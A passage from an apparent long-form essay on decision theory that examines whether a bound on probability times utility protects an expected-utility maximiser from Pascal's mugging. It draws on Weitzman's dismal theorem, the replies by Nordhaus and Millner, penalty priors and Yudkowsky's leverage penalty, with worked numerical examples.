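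The agent therefore violates the product bound for every finite n. This doesn't contradict the E|u|/P(X) result, whose premise fails here. Weitzman's prior is improper: its weights add up to infinity, so they cannot serve as probabilities until some data arrive. Replacing it with a genuine probability distribution that has the same tail would make the expected loss infinite before any data as well. An exact reading of a continuous quantity has a prior probability of zero, which leaves E|u|/P(X) undefined. But if E|u| is finite at the start, the averaging argument still guarantees a finite expectation after the reading, except for a set of readings whose total probability is zero. The expected loss can therefore be infinite after every sample only if utility was not integrable to begin with.

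The failure also depends on how fast utility falls. When η is 1, CRRA utility is the logarithm of consumption, which is Y itself. This also has no lower limit, but its expectation is finite whenever the forecast for Y has a mean. Geweke's abstract calls the existence of expected utility under CRRA "fragile" because it can depend on the distribution, prior information or how the agent forms its expectations.

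Weitzman generalises the example in his "dismal theorem". The distribution need not be normal. It can even rule out extreme outcomes for any known s, because a large enough s will stretch it down to any level. To keep the quantities finite, he puts a floor under consumption, which he derives from the rate at which people would trade consumption against the risk of catastrophe. With η = 2, a rate of 100 times present consumption implies a floor of about 1 per cent of present consumption, and a rate of 1,000 implies a floor of about 0.1 per cent. According to the theorem, for any fixed amount of data, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption grows without limit as the floor approaches zero.

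For any fixed floor, however, the same value approaches its true level as the data accumulate. The amount of data needed to bring it close to that level depends on the floor, and no single amount is enough for every floor. A floor bounds losses, and the product bound then holds at every state of knowledge. Its limit depends on the floor, which Weitzman thinks economists know very little about.

### Objections to Weitzman's argument

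Weitzman concluded that standard cost-benefit analyses of climate policy are unreliable if they leave out the extreme tail. William Nordhaus, whose models were among those Weitzman criticised, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. Millner later surveyed the dispute in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), grouping the criticisms by whether they concern policy, the tail or the utility function, and found only the last group persuasive.

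The policy criticism starts from the fact that Weitzman's model contains no decisions. Suppose the present generation can transfer an amount *a* of consumption to the future with certainty. Future consumption can then never fall below *a*, so with η = 2 and *a* = 0.01, future utility can never fall below −100. Making the transfer therefore satisfies the product bound, which doing nothing violates. Millner proves that under mild conditions the best transfer is more than zero but less than everything the present generation has, even though the first unit transferred has infinite value.

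Millner nevertheless doubts that this disposes of the problem, because nobody can make such a transfer with certainty. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. He considers a model in which the probability density of warming by T degrees falls like T⁻ᵍ and consumption falls like T⁻ᵞ. Expected utility is then finite only if

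g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With γ = 2, as in Nordhaus's model, and g = 2, which follows from a published model of climate feedbacks, η must be below 1.5. With γ at about 6.7, Weitzman's later estimate, η must be below about 1.15. If the policy does not make the tail thinner, no level of spending makes the expectation finite for an agent with η = 2.

Nordhaus's case against the tail itself depends partly on which quantity has the heavy tail. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he supposes that the probability density of consumption, rather than of its logarithm, follows a power law near zero, falling like Cᵏ. (This k is unrelated to Weitzman's prior.) Expected utility is then finite whenever η is less than k + 2, so an agent with η = 2 has a finite expected loss for any positive k. Whether a heavy tail violates the product bound therefore depends on its weight relative to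 the rate at which utility falls.

He also estimated the tail from economic history by fitting a power law to the large falls in output among 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods, drawn from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. By his calculation, the tail was heavy enough to trigger the theorem only if risk aversion was at least 4, which is higher than people normally show. The data are useful evidence about wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, but much weaker evidence about falls larger than any in the sample, which determine whether the expectation is finite.

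A ceiling on warming keeps utility bounded below only if consumption stays above some positive level at that temperature. Nordhaus uses an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years to argue for a ceiling of about 12 °C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Millner adds that in a simple physical model, warming at any given date has a ceiling even if eventual warming has none, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to adjust. Many economic models assume that consumption stays above some positive level, and Millner points out that in these models people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If zero consumption has any positive probability, expected utility is minus infinity for every η of 1 or more.

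The choice of prior for s is also open to dispute. Weitzman allows in a footnote that the expectation would be finite if the prior fell faster than any power of 1/s. Millner mentions a rival method of representing ignorance, the principle of maximum entropy, which gives an exponential prior for a positive quantity and, he says, leads to a thin-tailed forecast. The forecast is thin-tailed in his sense, since it falls faster than any power law, but in the example with normal data the expected loss averaged over s is still infinite. The expected loss for a given s grows like e to the power of s²/2, and an exponential prior falls only like e to the power of −rs for some constant r. To make the average finite, the agent needs a prior that falls at least about as fast as a bell curve with a small enough spread, or one that rules out values of s above some maximum. With either prior, the agent would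 be making a substantial claim about the world before seeing the data.

The last group of criticisms concerns how bad a catastrophe can be. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might destroy all consumption and that humanity could deflect for 10 trillion dollars. He says that under CRRA utility with η above 1, humanity should pay even if the probability of impact were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is fanaticism about losses, and he proposes instead that near-zero consumption is extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman (2009) replied to the earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, observing that Nordhaus used a CRRA function with η = 2 in his own climate model. If that function is unacceptable for extreme losses, Nordhaus's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of utility function.

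Millner agrees with Nordhaus that CRRA is the wrong function for this purpose, and shows that a closely related family of functions gives finite results even when the tail is heavy. He also finds a complication in deriving the value of a catastrophe from ordinary people's preferences. Even if every individual's utility is bounded, the total for society can fall without limit, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the sum however small their share of the population.

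## Whether the bound stops the mugger

Weitzman's forecasts violate the product bound because their expected losses are infinite. Bostrom's mugger makes a finite offer, worth only 100 utils to Pascal in expectation. If Pascal expects nothing larger from any other source, his beliefs satisfy the bound with a limit of 100, but he still hands over his wallet.

### "Bounded by what?"

In *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a reader complained that the axiom doesn't fix the size of its limit, asking "bounded by what?" If the limit is worth 20 happy years, the reader argued, muggers can rob Pascal until he can barely avoid starving. If it is worth less, he probably won't bother to save for retirement.

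The bound still lets muggers take a lot from Pascal. In his units, 20 happy years is about 7,305 utils. A mugger whose promise is worth 7,000 utils in expectation can demand anything worth less than that to Pascal, up to about 19 happy years. Muggers can also take smaller amounts repeatedly. Suppose each promise is worth 100 utils in expectation, as in Bostrom's dialogue, and Pascal hands over ten livres for it. When the mugger fails to return the next day, that expected gain disappears, and another mugger can make a new promise. Ten livres mean more to Pascal as he gets poorer, so he will eventually refuse, but only when the next ten are worth more to him than 100 happy days. By then he is presumably close to starving. The bound may have held throughout, because he never expected much more than 100 utils from anyone.

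The limit follows from what an agent believes and values, and nobody chooses it. If saving gives Pascal a 90 per cent chance of 20 happy years, the product of probability and utility is about 6,575 utils, and his limit must be at least that high. The worry about retirement treats the limit as a cap that makes him ignore any value above it, which the axiom doesn't ask him to do. But this correction doesn't help the axiom much, because a limit high enough for a comfortable retirement is also high enough for a mugger's promise with the same product.

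The same reader noticed that a limit of B on probability times utility allows an event to have a utility of up to B divided by its probability. The maximum utility is therefore B for an event that is certain and far higher for a very unlikely one, which the reader found unintuitive. The axiom keeps the ordinary trade-off between probability and utility in expected utility theory, where halving the probability of a prize and doubling its utility leaves its contribution to expected utility unchanged.

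Suppose, for example, that an agent with a limit of 10 can have 9 utils for certain or a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of 10¹¹ utils, with nothing otherwise. The prize contributes

10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 10

Under the gamble, any event therefore has a product of 10 if it includes winning the prize and 0 otherwise. No event under the sure option has a product above 9. Both options are within the limit, so the agent takes the gamble because 10 is more than 9, even though it has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of getting anything. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³¹ utils would be just as attractive. A limit of 9.5 would rule out both gambles, but it would also rule out receiving 10 utils for certain.

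The bound does guarantee that sufficiently remote chances contribute little. For any δ above zero, there is a probability ε such that every event less probable than ε has a product smaller than δ in absolute value. Because utility is integrable, there is a positive K such that outcomes with utilities above K or below −K contribute less than δ/2 in absolute terms. If ε is δ/(2K), the other outcomes in any event less probable than ε also contribute less than δ/2.

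ε depends on what the agent already believes. If the agent has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of 10¹¹ utils, the ε for δ = 1 can be no higher than 10⁻¹⁰, because an event with that probability contributes 10 utils to expected utility. If it has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³¹ utils, ε can be no higher than 10⁻³⁰. The bound therefore rules out an endless series of ever less probable events that add ever more to expected utility, but it still allows a single event of almost any improbability to decide what the agent does.

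### Credences and fanatical preferences

The axiom also does not prevent an agent from being fanatical. It restricts the agent's actual credences, whereas fanaticism is a way of ranking prospects whose probabilities are stipulated.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss nearly the same property under the name "recklessness", and their opening example shows how little the axiom has to contribute here. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After n swaps the ticket gives 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ, so if each year is worth one unit of utility, its expected utility is

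0.999ⁿ × 10ⁿ = 9.99ⁿ

The expected value is finite for every n, so the holder of any ticket satisfies the product bound. It also rises with every swap, so a maximiser keeps swapping. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has an expected value of about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ years and less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

The axiom does limit the agent's credence that such an evening will happen. Let qₙ be its credence, before the devil appears, that it will end up with the ticket for 10ⁿ years. These events are mutually exclusive, so the sum of qₙ × 9.99ⁿ must be finite. If qₙ is 20⁻ⁿ, the sum from n = 1 upwards is about one year. If qₙ is 5⁻ⁿ, the sum is infinite and the agent violates the axiom. An agent that satisfies the axiom will be confident that the devil won't come, but if he does come and it believes his odds, it will accept all 50,000 swaps.

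Wilkinson compares saving one life for certain, by giving $2,000 for malaria bednets, with funding research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. If the utility scale includes infinity, any positive credence in the infinite outcome violates the product bound. To satisfy the bound, the agent would have to give that outcome zero credence, which conditionalization could never raise. A finite version avoids this problem. Kosonen's long-shot charity saves ten lives in expectation, so it satisfies a limit of ten lives and still beats saving one for certain.

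Some people want to refuse the mugger without refusing every long shot. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers, each for the same pocket change. A shifty man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. A warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children offers to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have equal expected value, and thinks he may refuse the first but must accept the second. The product bound can't distinguish between them, because it depends only on probability multiplied by utility. Kaczmarek's explanation is that magic would force him to discard his best understanding of the world, whereas snow would not. He concludes that someone can have fanatical preferences without being unusually easy to mug.

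### When the mugger chooses the number

Even if Pascal's current limit is low, the mugger may be able to raise it by talking. The contributor to *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* who accused him of crafting Pascal's state of knowledge had in mind a family of states that differ only in a single number. Let X(n) be what Pascal knows once the mugger has named n, and let E be the event that the mugger keeps his promise. The contributor's rival condition is that the product must stay bounded as n varies:

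for every such family there is a finite number C such that, for every n, |P(E|X(n)) × U(E|X(n))| ≤ C

Unlike the product bound, this condition sets one limit for everything the mugger might choose to name.

The contributor first described a violation as a product that exceeds any given amount for some n, and later as a product that tends to infinity. The first wording is better because it covers a product that equals n when n is prime and 0 otherwise. That product doesn't tend to infinity, but a mugger can make it as large as he likes by naming only primes. A product that never converges is harmless if it stays bounded. In the contributor's example, an agent values a heap of pebbles at 1 if their number is prime and at 0 if it isn't. With a fixed credence of one half, the product keeps switching between ½ and 0 and never exceeds ½.

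Another contributor argued that the condition leads to absurdity. "I am conscious" is certain for anyone who thinks it, and being conscious is worth a great deal, so the condition seems to require people to disbelieve something they cannot doubt. The reply was that the statement contains no number for anyone to increase, and that its probability times its utility is a single finite amount, though it may be large.

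The product bound can hold when the rival condition fails. Suppose Pascal expects a mugger to name some whole number n from 1 upwards, with probability 2⁻ⁿ for each n. Naming n means promising 6ⁿ utils, and Pascal's credence that a mugger who has named n will deliver is 4⁻ⁿ. Leaving out the price of the wallet, the promise is then worth

4⁻ⁿ × 6ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ

| Number named | Pascal's prior probability of hearing it | Utils promised | Credence that he delivers | Product |
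|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 6 | 1 in 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 7,776 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 60,466,176 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 57.7 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 3,325 |
| 50 | about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 8.1 × 10³⁸ | about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | about 638 million |

Before the mugger speaks, Pascal's expected gain is the average of these products, weighted by the probability of hearing each number:

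½ × 1.5 + ¼ × 1.5² + ⅛ × 1.5³ + … = ¾ + 9/16 + 27/64 + … = 3

Utility is therefore integrable at the start, which guarantees a limit C on probability times utility in every later state of knowledge that initially had positive probability. Once Pascal has heard n, the smallest C that works is 1.5ⁿ. He never violates the product bound, but no single C covers every n. A mugger who wants an estate worth 10,000 utils need only name 23, since 1.5²³ is about 11,223.

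The product bound can hold even if Pascal's credence doesn't fall as the promises grow. He could give every promise a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, whatever its size, provided he thought large promises were rare enough for the expected size of a promise to be finite. The fixed credence that led him to hand over his wallet in Bostrom's dialogue is therefore compatible with the axiom.

The proposer of the axiom replied that this gives the mugger too much power over Pascal's beliefs. The critic answered that the mugger needs very little power, because Pascal only has to believe that the mugger has named n, which he can hear for himself. The proposer then saw no reason why the limit should be unbounded over the things a mugger might say, even if it is unbounded over all possible evidence. When pressed for a proof that the axiom rules this out, the proposer conceded that it doesn't.

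The proposer's reply fails against the formal objection because the axiom allows prior credences that let the mugger exploit Pascal, as the worked example shows. The reply has some force when the evidence is ordinary. Much of the evidence that would raise Pascal's limit, such as the Seine turning to wine, is beyond the power of a man without magic. Pascal also decides how much weight to give to what he hears, so the mugger can exploit him only if his prior credences allow it.

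The product bound still restricts the mugger more than the example suggests. Pascal's prior in the example gives numbers above 20 a probability of less than one in a million, which is strange because people can say a large number as easily as a small one. Suppose instead that he expects muggers to name n with a probability proportional to 1/n². If he still thought they would deliver with probability 4⁻ⁿ, his expected gain would be infinite before anyone spoke. So if he gives any positive credence to the 1/n² view, the axiom requires him to believe that, if that view is true, muggers keep their larger promises less often than this.

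That requirement slows the mugger but doesn't stop him. If the credence in the promise is √n × 6⁻ⁿ, the product of probability and utility is √n. The sum of √n/n² is finite, so the bound holds, but the mugger can still reach a product of 10,000 by naming n = 100 million, a nine-digit number.

The rival condition could also prevent an agent from coming to believe in very large amounts of utility, though its author was "pretty sure" that it would not. Evidence of real benefits can also come in families whose members differ only in a number. Let E be the event that the Operator has given Pascal n happy days, and let X(n) be the state of knowledge in which Pascal has learned E and nothing else has changed. Then P(E|X(n)) is 1 and U(E|X(n)) is n, so their product is n. A condition on every such family would therefore require, as a uniform bound does, either bounded utility or certainty that no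 such evidence could arrive for large n.

The condition has to apply only to numbers that someone can name without producing anything. The later phrase "the mugger said X(n)" fits that reading. The restricted condition allows unbounded utility and protects Pascal however often muggers name large numbers, because if every product is at most C, their average is at most C under any forecast of what he will hear. But it can't replace the product bound, because it doesn't apply to a St. Petersburg game in which nobody names anything.

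The rival condition also doesn't specify how large the bound can be. Suppose Pascal's credence in a promise of 6ⁿ utils is 5 × 6⁻ⁿ. The product is then 5 for every n, so the condition holds with C = 5. Pascal will refuse a mugger who asks for more than 5 utils, but he will hand over a wallet worth 1 util whatever n the mugger names. To refuse every mugger who asks for the wallet, he needs every product to be at most 1, which neither condition requires.

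### Planning for the next mugger

Pascal might do better to decide how to respond before he hears an offer. The original poster in the thread thought this would solve Yudkowsky's version of the problem, in which the stranger makes a threat. The stranger has no reason to threaten an agent that has committed to ignoring blackmail. But Bostrom's mugger offers what looks like a good trade. In *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a commenter points out that a mugging requires another agent who acts strategically, and suspects that an expected value maximiser could avoid it with a decision rule better suited to strategic interactions. The commenter calls this speculation and offers no concrete rule.

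Russell tests a more modest idea in a dialogue set after Pascal has lost his wallet. His friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on expected utility maximisers with unbounded utility functions, and that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal is delighted, because another mugging means more expected utility. He would give the same answer to a worry raised in the LessWrong thread, that anyone who pays once invites everyone else to ask for ten dollars. If he gives up 1 util for each offer worth 100, he has good reason to want more people to ask.

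Another contributor to the thread argued that Pascal should refuse because the game may be impossible to win, in which case every attempt would fail for the same reason and he could play for ever and get nothing. He is right not to count on repetition. If every promise depends on whether magic exists, a million muggers may give him hardly more chance of a reward than one does. But an expected-utility maximiser would still pay, because the expected utility of a collection of offers is the sum of their expected utilities, even when they all succeed or fail together.

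Arnauld asks whether Pascal would still pay if he chose his plan now and bound himself to follow it. Pascal reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's mugger may look more or less honest. For each possible appearance, Pascal already has a conditional credence p that a mugger who looks like that will deliver.
2. When he sees the mugger, he will conditionalize, so p becomes his new credence. The mugger will then offer u utils for a wallet worth 1.
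3. If pu is greater than 1, paying is better by Pascal's present lights, given that he is in that situation.
4. The best plan is therefore to pay in every such situation.

The same reasoning applies when the mugger names n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A plan to pay whatever number he names has an expected surplus of 3 − 1 = 2 utils. Refusing to pay for any particular n would reduce that surplus, because the expected gain from paying, 1.5ⁿ utils, is always greater than the 1 util lost by paying. An agent that expects to update correctly therefore has no reason to commit in advance to refusing.

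Arnauld therefore turns to the possibility that Pascal will update badly. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁹ and Pascal takes it to be 10⁻¹⁶, he will accept a bad deal. People find it very hard to estimate or reason with probabilities this small, so Pascal should make a plan that allows for his own mistakes.

The argument begins with a simple model. Half of all muggers are High, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest given how they look, and half are Low, with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he guesses High or Low at random. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate of this probability and promises 1.5 utils divided by it, so the offer always seems to Pascal to be worth 1.5 utils.

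Because Pascal's guess carries no information, the probability he should now use for planning is the same after either guess:

½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷

| Pascal's guess | Utils promised | Apparent worth of the offer | Worth by his present lights | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 | Refuse |
| Low | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 7,500 | Pay |

If Pascal guesses High, he is probably being too optimistic and should keep his wallet. If he guesses Low, he may well be underestimating a mugger who has promised ten thousand times as much. He admits that trusting only the least trustworthy muggers seems bizarre.

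Pascal also objects that someone who knows his guesses are worthless should ignore them. He could treat his own estimate as evidence, work out how likely the mugger is to be honest given that he made that estimate, and adopt that probability as his credence. If he did this reliably, he would again pay whenever the offer looked good. Arnauld replies that Pascal could get this correction wrong too. Pascal thinks he could leave his credence unchanged in such a simple case, and Arnauld concedes that a better model should allow Pascal some ability to judge character.

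The simple model offers little protection. After a guess of High, an offer is really worth about half what it seems to be worth. That is enough reason to reject an offer that seems worth 1.5 utils, but not one that seems worth 100, like the offer for which Pascal gave up his wallet.

Arnauld's next model therefore includes a stronger tendency to overestimate. It uses log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Suppose Pascal's estimates are normally distributed around the true value on this scale, so that he is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. His errors then average out in log odds, but the probabilities he estimates are too high on average. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle value.

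Before he meets the mugger, Pascal expects the true log odds to be around −16, with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors in his estimates have a standard deviation of 3. Russell calculates that he should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. With that correction, he would refuse an offer that seemed worth 100 times the wallet but accept one that seemed worth 1,000 times the wallet. He should multiply an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500, and so accept an offer that seems worth a thousandth of a util.

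The discount of 225 is hard to reproduce from the distributions Russell states. Given an estimate of 10⁻¹², they imply a median of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the true probability. But expected utility depends on the mean, and the small chance that the true probability is much higher raises the mean to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². On this calculation, Pascal should slightly *increase* his estimate and accept the hundredfold offer. He should divide his estimate by 100 or more only when it is above about 3 × 10⁻⁹. As in Russell's calculation, Pascal should discount high estimates and increase low ones, but he gets much less protection.

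Whichever figures are right, the correction can't protect Pascal from every offer. It depends on how honest the mugger seems, not on how much he promises, so if Pascal divides his estimate by 225, the mugger can multiply his promise by 225. Wider errors may call for a different factor, but as Arnauld acknowledges, the factor will always be finite, and some extreme offers will still be worth accepting.

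The narrower cause of the preference for dishonest-looking muggers is that each mugger tailors his promise to Pascal's estimate of his honesty. In the log-odds model, if one mugger seems ten times as likely to be honest as another, Pascal's corrected credence in him is only about twice as high. But the more honest-looking mugger promises a tenth as much, so his offer is worth about a fifth of the other's. If both promised the same reward, Pascal should prefer the one who seemed more honest.

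Arnauld sees a practical use for the model in charity. He imagines people in the twenty-first century choosing between providing nets, whose protection against deadly fevers they understand well, and trying to build magical machines that would help far more people if the attempt succeeded. Nobody is inflating the rewards to exploit them, and they estimate the odds as best they can. If they tend to overestimate tiny probabilities, they should scale down the machines' expected utility. Pascal reminds him that a surprisingly low estimate may need scaling up. But since the size of the benefit doesn't depend on the estimate, this correction wouldn't make a project more attractive merely because it seemed less likely to work.

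Arnauld finally asks how confident Pascal is about his utilities, and Pascal agrees that he must think more about his plans. If he tends to overestimate the value of what muggers promise, he should scale down his estimate of that value as well. With a fixed credence in the promise, this correction would protect him from every offer only if it grew at least roughly in proportion to the reward.

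## Which beliefs keep the product bounded

A correction that grew in proportion to the reward would amount to a belief that larger promises are less likely to come true, and several writers think Pascal should hold that belief from the start. A *penalty prior* is a starting assignment of probabilities that makes claims less probable as their stakes grow. If the penalty is steep enough, utility is integrable, and the product bound follows without a separate axiom. Other writers start from a *universal prior*, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Under the usual universal priors, the bound fails for every unbounded utility function that a computer could calculate.

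### Credence that falls with the promise

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) describes a game in which two people each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The two games are equivalent, because m × 1/n is greater than 1 exactly when m is greater than n. Bostrom's Pascal is in the first player's position when he states his credence before hearing the promise.

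Baumann replies to the mugger that Pascal has no fixed credence that the mugger will keep *any* promise he makes. Such a credence would have to be independent of what the mugger promises, and Branwen reports that Baumann finds this "extremely implausible". Pascal did lower his credence as the offers in livres grew, and Baumann observes that the mugger doesn't object to this.

The original poster in *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejected Baumann's reply because the same magic could deliver any amount. Let r be Pascal's credence that the mugger can produce any finite amount of utility, and let w(N) be his credence that such a mugger, having promised N utils, will produce them. His credence in the promise is then at least r × w(N). If r is above zero, that credence can fall in proportion to 1/N only if w(N) falls at least that fast. Pascal would have to think such a mugger about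 a trillion times less likely to keep a promise of 10¹⁸ utils than a promise of 10⁶, although neither takes the mugger any effort.

He could instead set r to zero and suppose that every mugger's powers have a finite limit. If his credence that they extend to N utils falls like 1/N, so does his credence in the promise. He can still give some credence to magic stronger than any particular finite amount, but none to unlimited magic. Another contributor to the thread doubted that powers are distributed like this, because a simple computation might be able to interfere with other computations and so have enormous effects without being complex itself.

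### How steep the penalty must be

Suppose Pascal adopts the 1/N penalty exactly, so that his chance of receiving at least N utils is 1/N for every N from 1 upwards. A promise of N utils is then worth N × 1/N = 1, however large it is. But his expected utility is infinite. If N can take any value and not just whole numbers, its probability density is 1/N², and the rewards between 1 and M contribute

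∫ N × (1/N²) dN = ln M

The contribution is only 13.8 when M is a million utils and about 230 when M is a googol (10¹⁰⁰), and M has to reach about 10⁴³⁴ before it exceeds 1,000. It still grows without limit as M increases. As in the St. Petersburg game, the total across offers can be infinite even when the product for each offer is bounded.

One contributor to the thread suggested combining a 1/N prior with a utility function that grows more slowly than the quantity promised. Let N be a number of happy days, and let its utility be √N. The expected utility is now

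∫ √N × (1/N²) dN = 2

or about 1.86 if the number of days must be whole. Utility still has no upper limit, and no event has a product above 2.

Making utility grow more slowly than the number of days does not always make the expectation finite. If the utility of N days is N/ln N for N above 3, a single offer of N days is worth 1/ln N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The expectation is still infinite, because the integral of 1/(N ln N) up to M grows like ln(ln M). If the utility is N/(ln N)² instead, the expectation is finite. Pascal could also keep utility proportional to days and make the penalty slightly steeper. If the chance of at least N days is 1/N¹·⁰¹, he expects 101 days.

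The same contributor thought that a prior favouring simple hypotheses already imposes a 1/N penalty. It does for most numbers, since there isn't enough probability to give many large numbers more than that. The exceptions are numbers with short descriptions, which are the ones a mugger would name.

Branwen argues that credence in the mugger's promise should fall in exact proportion to the size of the reward. If credence falls more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can raise his offer until Pascal accepts. If it falls faster, the mugger can divide one enormous promise into many small ones with a higher total expected utility. Branwen claims that a proportional fall avoids both problems, because the total expected utility is the same however the mugger divides the offer.

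The arithmetic does not support this.

| Credence in a promise of N utils | Worth of one promise of 1,000,000 utils | Worth of 1,000 promises of 1,000 utils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 for every N | 1 | 1 |
| 1/N | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1/N² | 0.000001 | 1 |

If credence falls like 1/Nᵃ, dividing a promise into m equal parts multiplies its total expected value by mᵃ. Splitting makes no difference only when a is zero. Credence is then the same for every size of promise, which is what Bostrom's mugger exploited. The argument therefore counts against proportional penalties (a = 1) as well as steeper ones (a > 1).

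It assumes, however, that Pascal considers each promise separately. He also has beliefs about the total he will receive, and the penalty can apply to those. Suppose his chance of receiving at least t utils from all the promises together is never more than 1/t². His expected total is then at most

1 + ∫ (1/t²) dt = 2

with the integral running from 1 to infinity, no matter how many promises there are. If a mugger makes a billion promises of 1,000 utils each, Pascal's average credence in them can be no more than 2 in a trillion, though he might have given a single such promise one in a million. Whether he should trust a promise less because it comes with many others depends on where they come from. It makes sense if one man with limited means is behind them all, and much less sense if they come from a billion unconnected people.

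The product bound does not itself require Pascal to treat the promises this way. If he keeps his credence of one in a million in each of the billion promises, they are worth a million utils in total, which is a large but finite limit. Splitting breaks the bound only if Pascal's forecast allows the number of promises to grow quickly enough.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, describe such a case. Their Pascal puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), and the chance that the mugger will promise x days at 1 in 2ˣ. His expected gain is about two billionths of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that whenever he would have promised x days, 2ˣ other muggers are silently promising the same. The 2ˣ muggers offset the 1-in-2ˣ chance of the promise, and the terms of the sum become

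x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The terms approach one millionth instead of zero, so their sum is infinite. Pascal gives the Boss's story a credence of one in 10¹⁸, but a fixed fraction of an infinite sum is still infinite. He can avoid this by making his penalty exponential in x. The mugger replies that this is ad hoc, since Pascal accepted his first function until it implied that he should hand over his wallet. A penalty on the total reward would not need revising for each new story, but Pascal would still need a reason to adopt it other than wanting to keep his wallet.

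### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson offered such a reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Branwen quotes his suggestion that a random person's claims about what he can do are a poor guide to whether many people will be hurt. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, developed this into a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if it were true.

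The idea is that few people can be in a position to decide the fate of many others. If at most ten people's decisions can settle an event, and at most ten such events can settle one person's fate, then an agent picked at random has a chance of at most 100/X of being responsible for the fate of X people. This bound follows from counting the people in a finite world, so it does not depend on anyone's wish to refuse Pascal's mugger.

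Yudkowsky thinks a penalty for complexity is not enough by itself. A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to specify starts with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, low enough to offset a promise to save a googol lives. Offsetting a promise to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol) would take more than a googol bits.

Yudkowsky's main worry about the leverage penalty is that it may leave the agent unable to respond to strong evidence. In the title story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The victim declines because he thinks he is very unlikely to be able to do so much good. The mugger then opens a fiery gap in the sky, and the victim still refuses. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, the victim would need evidence that is a googolplex times likelier if the mugger is honest than if he isn't, and Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience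 could supply a ratio of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶. A few days later, a colleague shows the victim simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. He rejects them too, because they imply that humanity could one day create a googolplex people.

The penalty causes much less trouble at realistic stakes. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more than that by looking around a room. This also weakens Branwen's objection that people would have to start by assuming humanity has only a one-in-billions or one-in-trillions chance of affecting global warming. They would have to start there, but 40 bits of evidence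 are enough to offset odds of a trillion to one.

Branwen's other objection is harder to answer. In an infinite universe, everyone could be in a position to affect X people, so the counting argument no longer makes such positions rare. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to finite networks of causes and suggests that infinity itself may cause the problem.

Even at enormous stakes, the victim can respond to evidence without coming to believe the mugger. Let N be the number of lives promised, and suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is honest. The victim's credence rises from 1/N to about 10⁹/N, and paying is now worth

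(10⁹/N) × N = 10⁹ lives

The value of paying depends on the strength of the evidence and not on N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. If the victim's product before the miracle was 1, evidence that initially had a probability of 10⁻⁹ cannot raise it above 10⁹.

Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious", because the victim hands over the money while still almost certain that it will achieve nothing. He says that if he saw the gap in the sky, he would conclude that he had misjudged the prior probability. He accepts that this is not a Bayesian update, but defends it by arguing that nobody has the computing power to work out all the consequences of their beliefs in advance. However, the earlier guarantee that a limit will survive new evidence applies only to agents that conditionalize. An agent that can replace its prior may adopt one under which the expectation is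 infinite.

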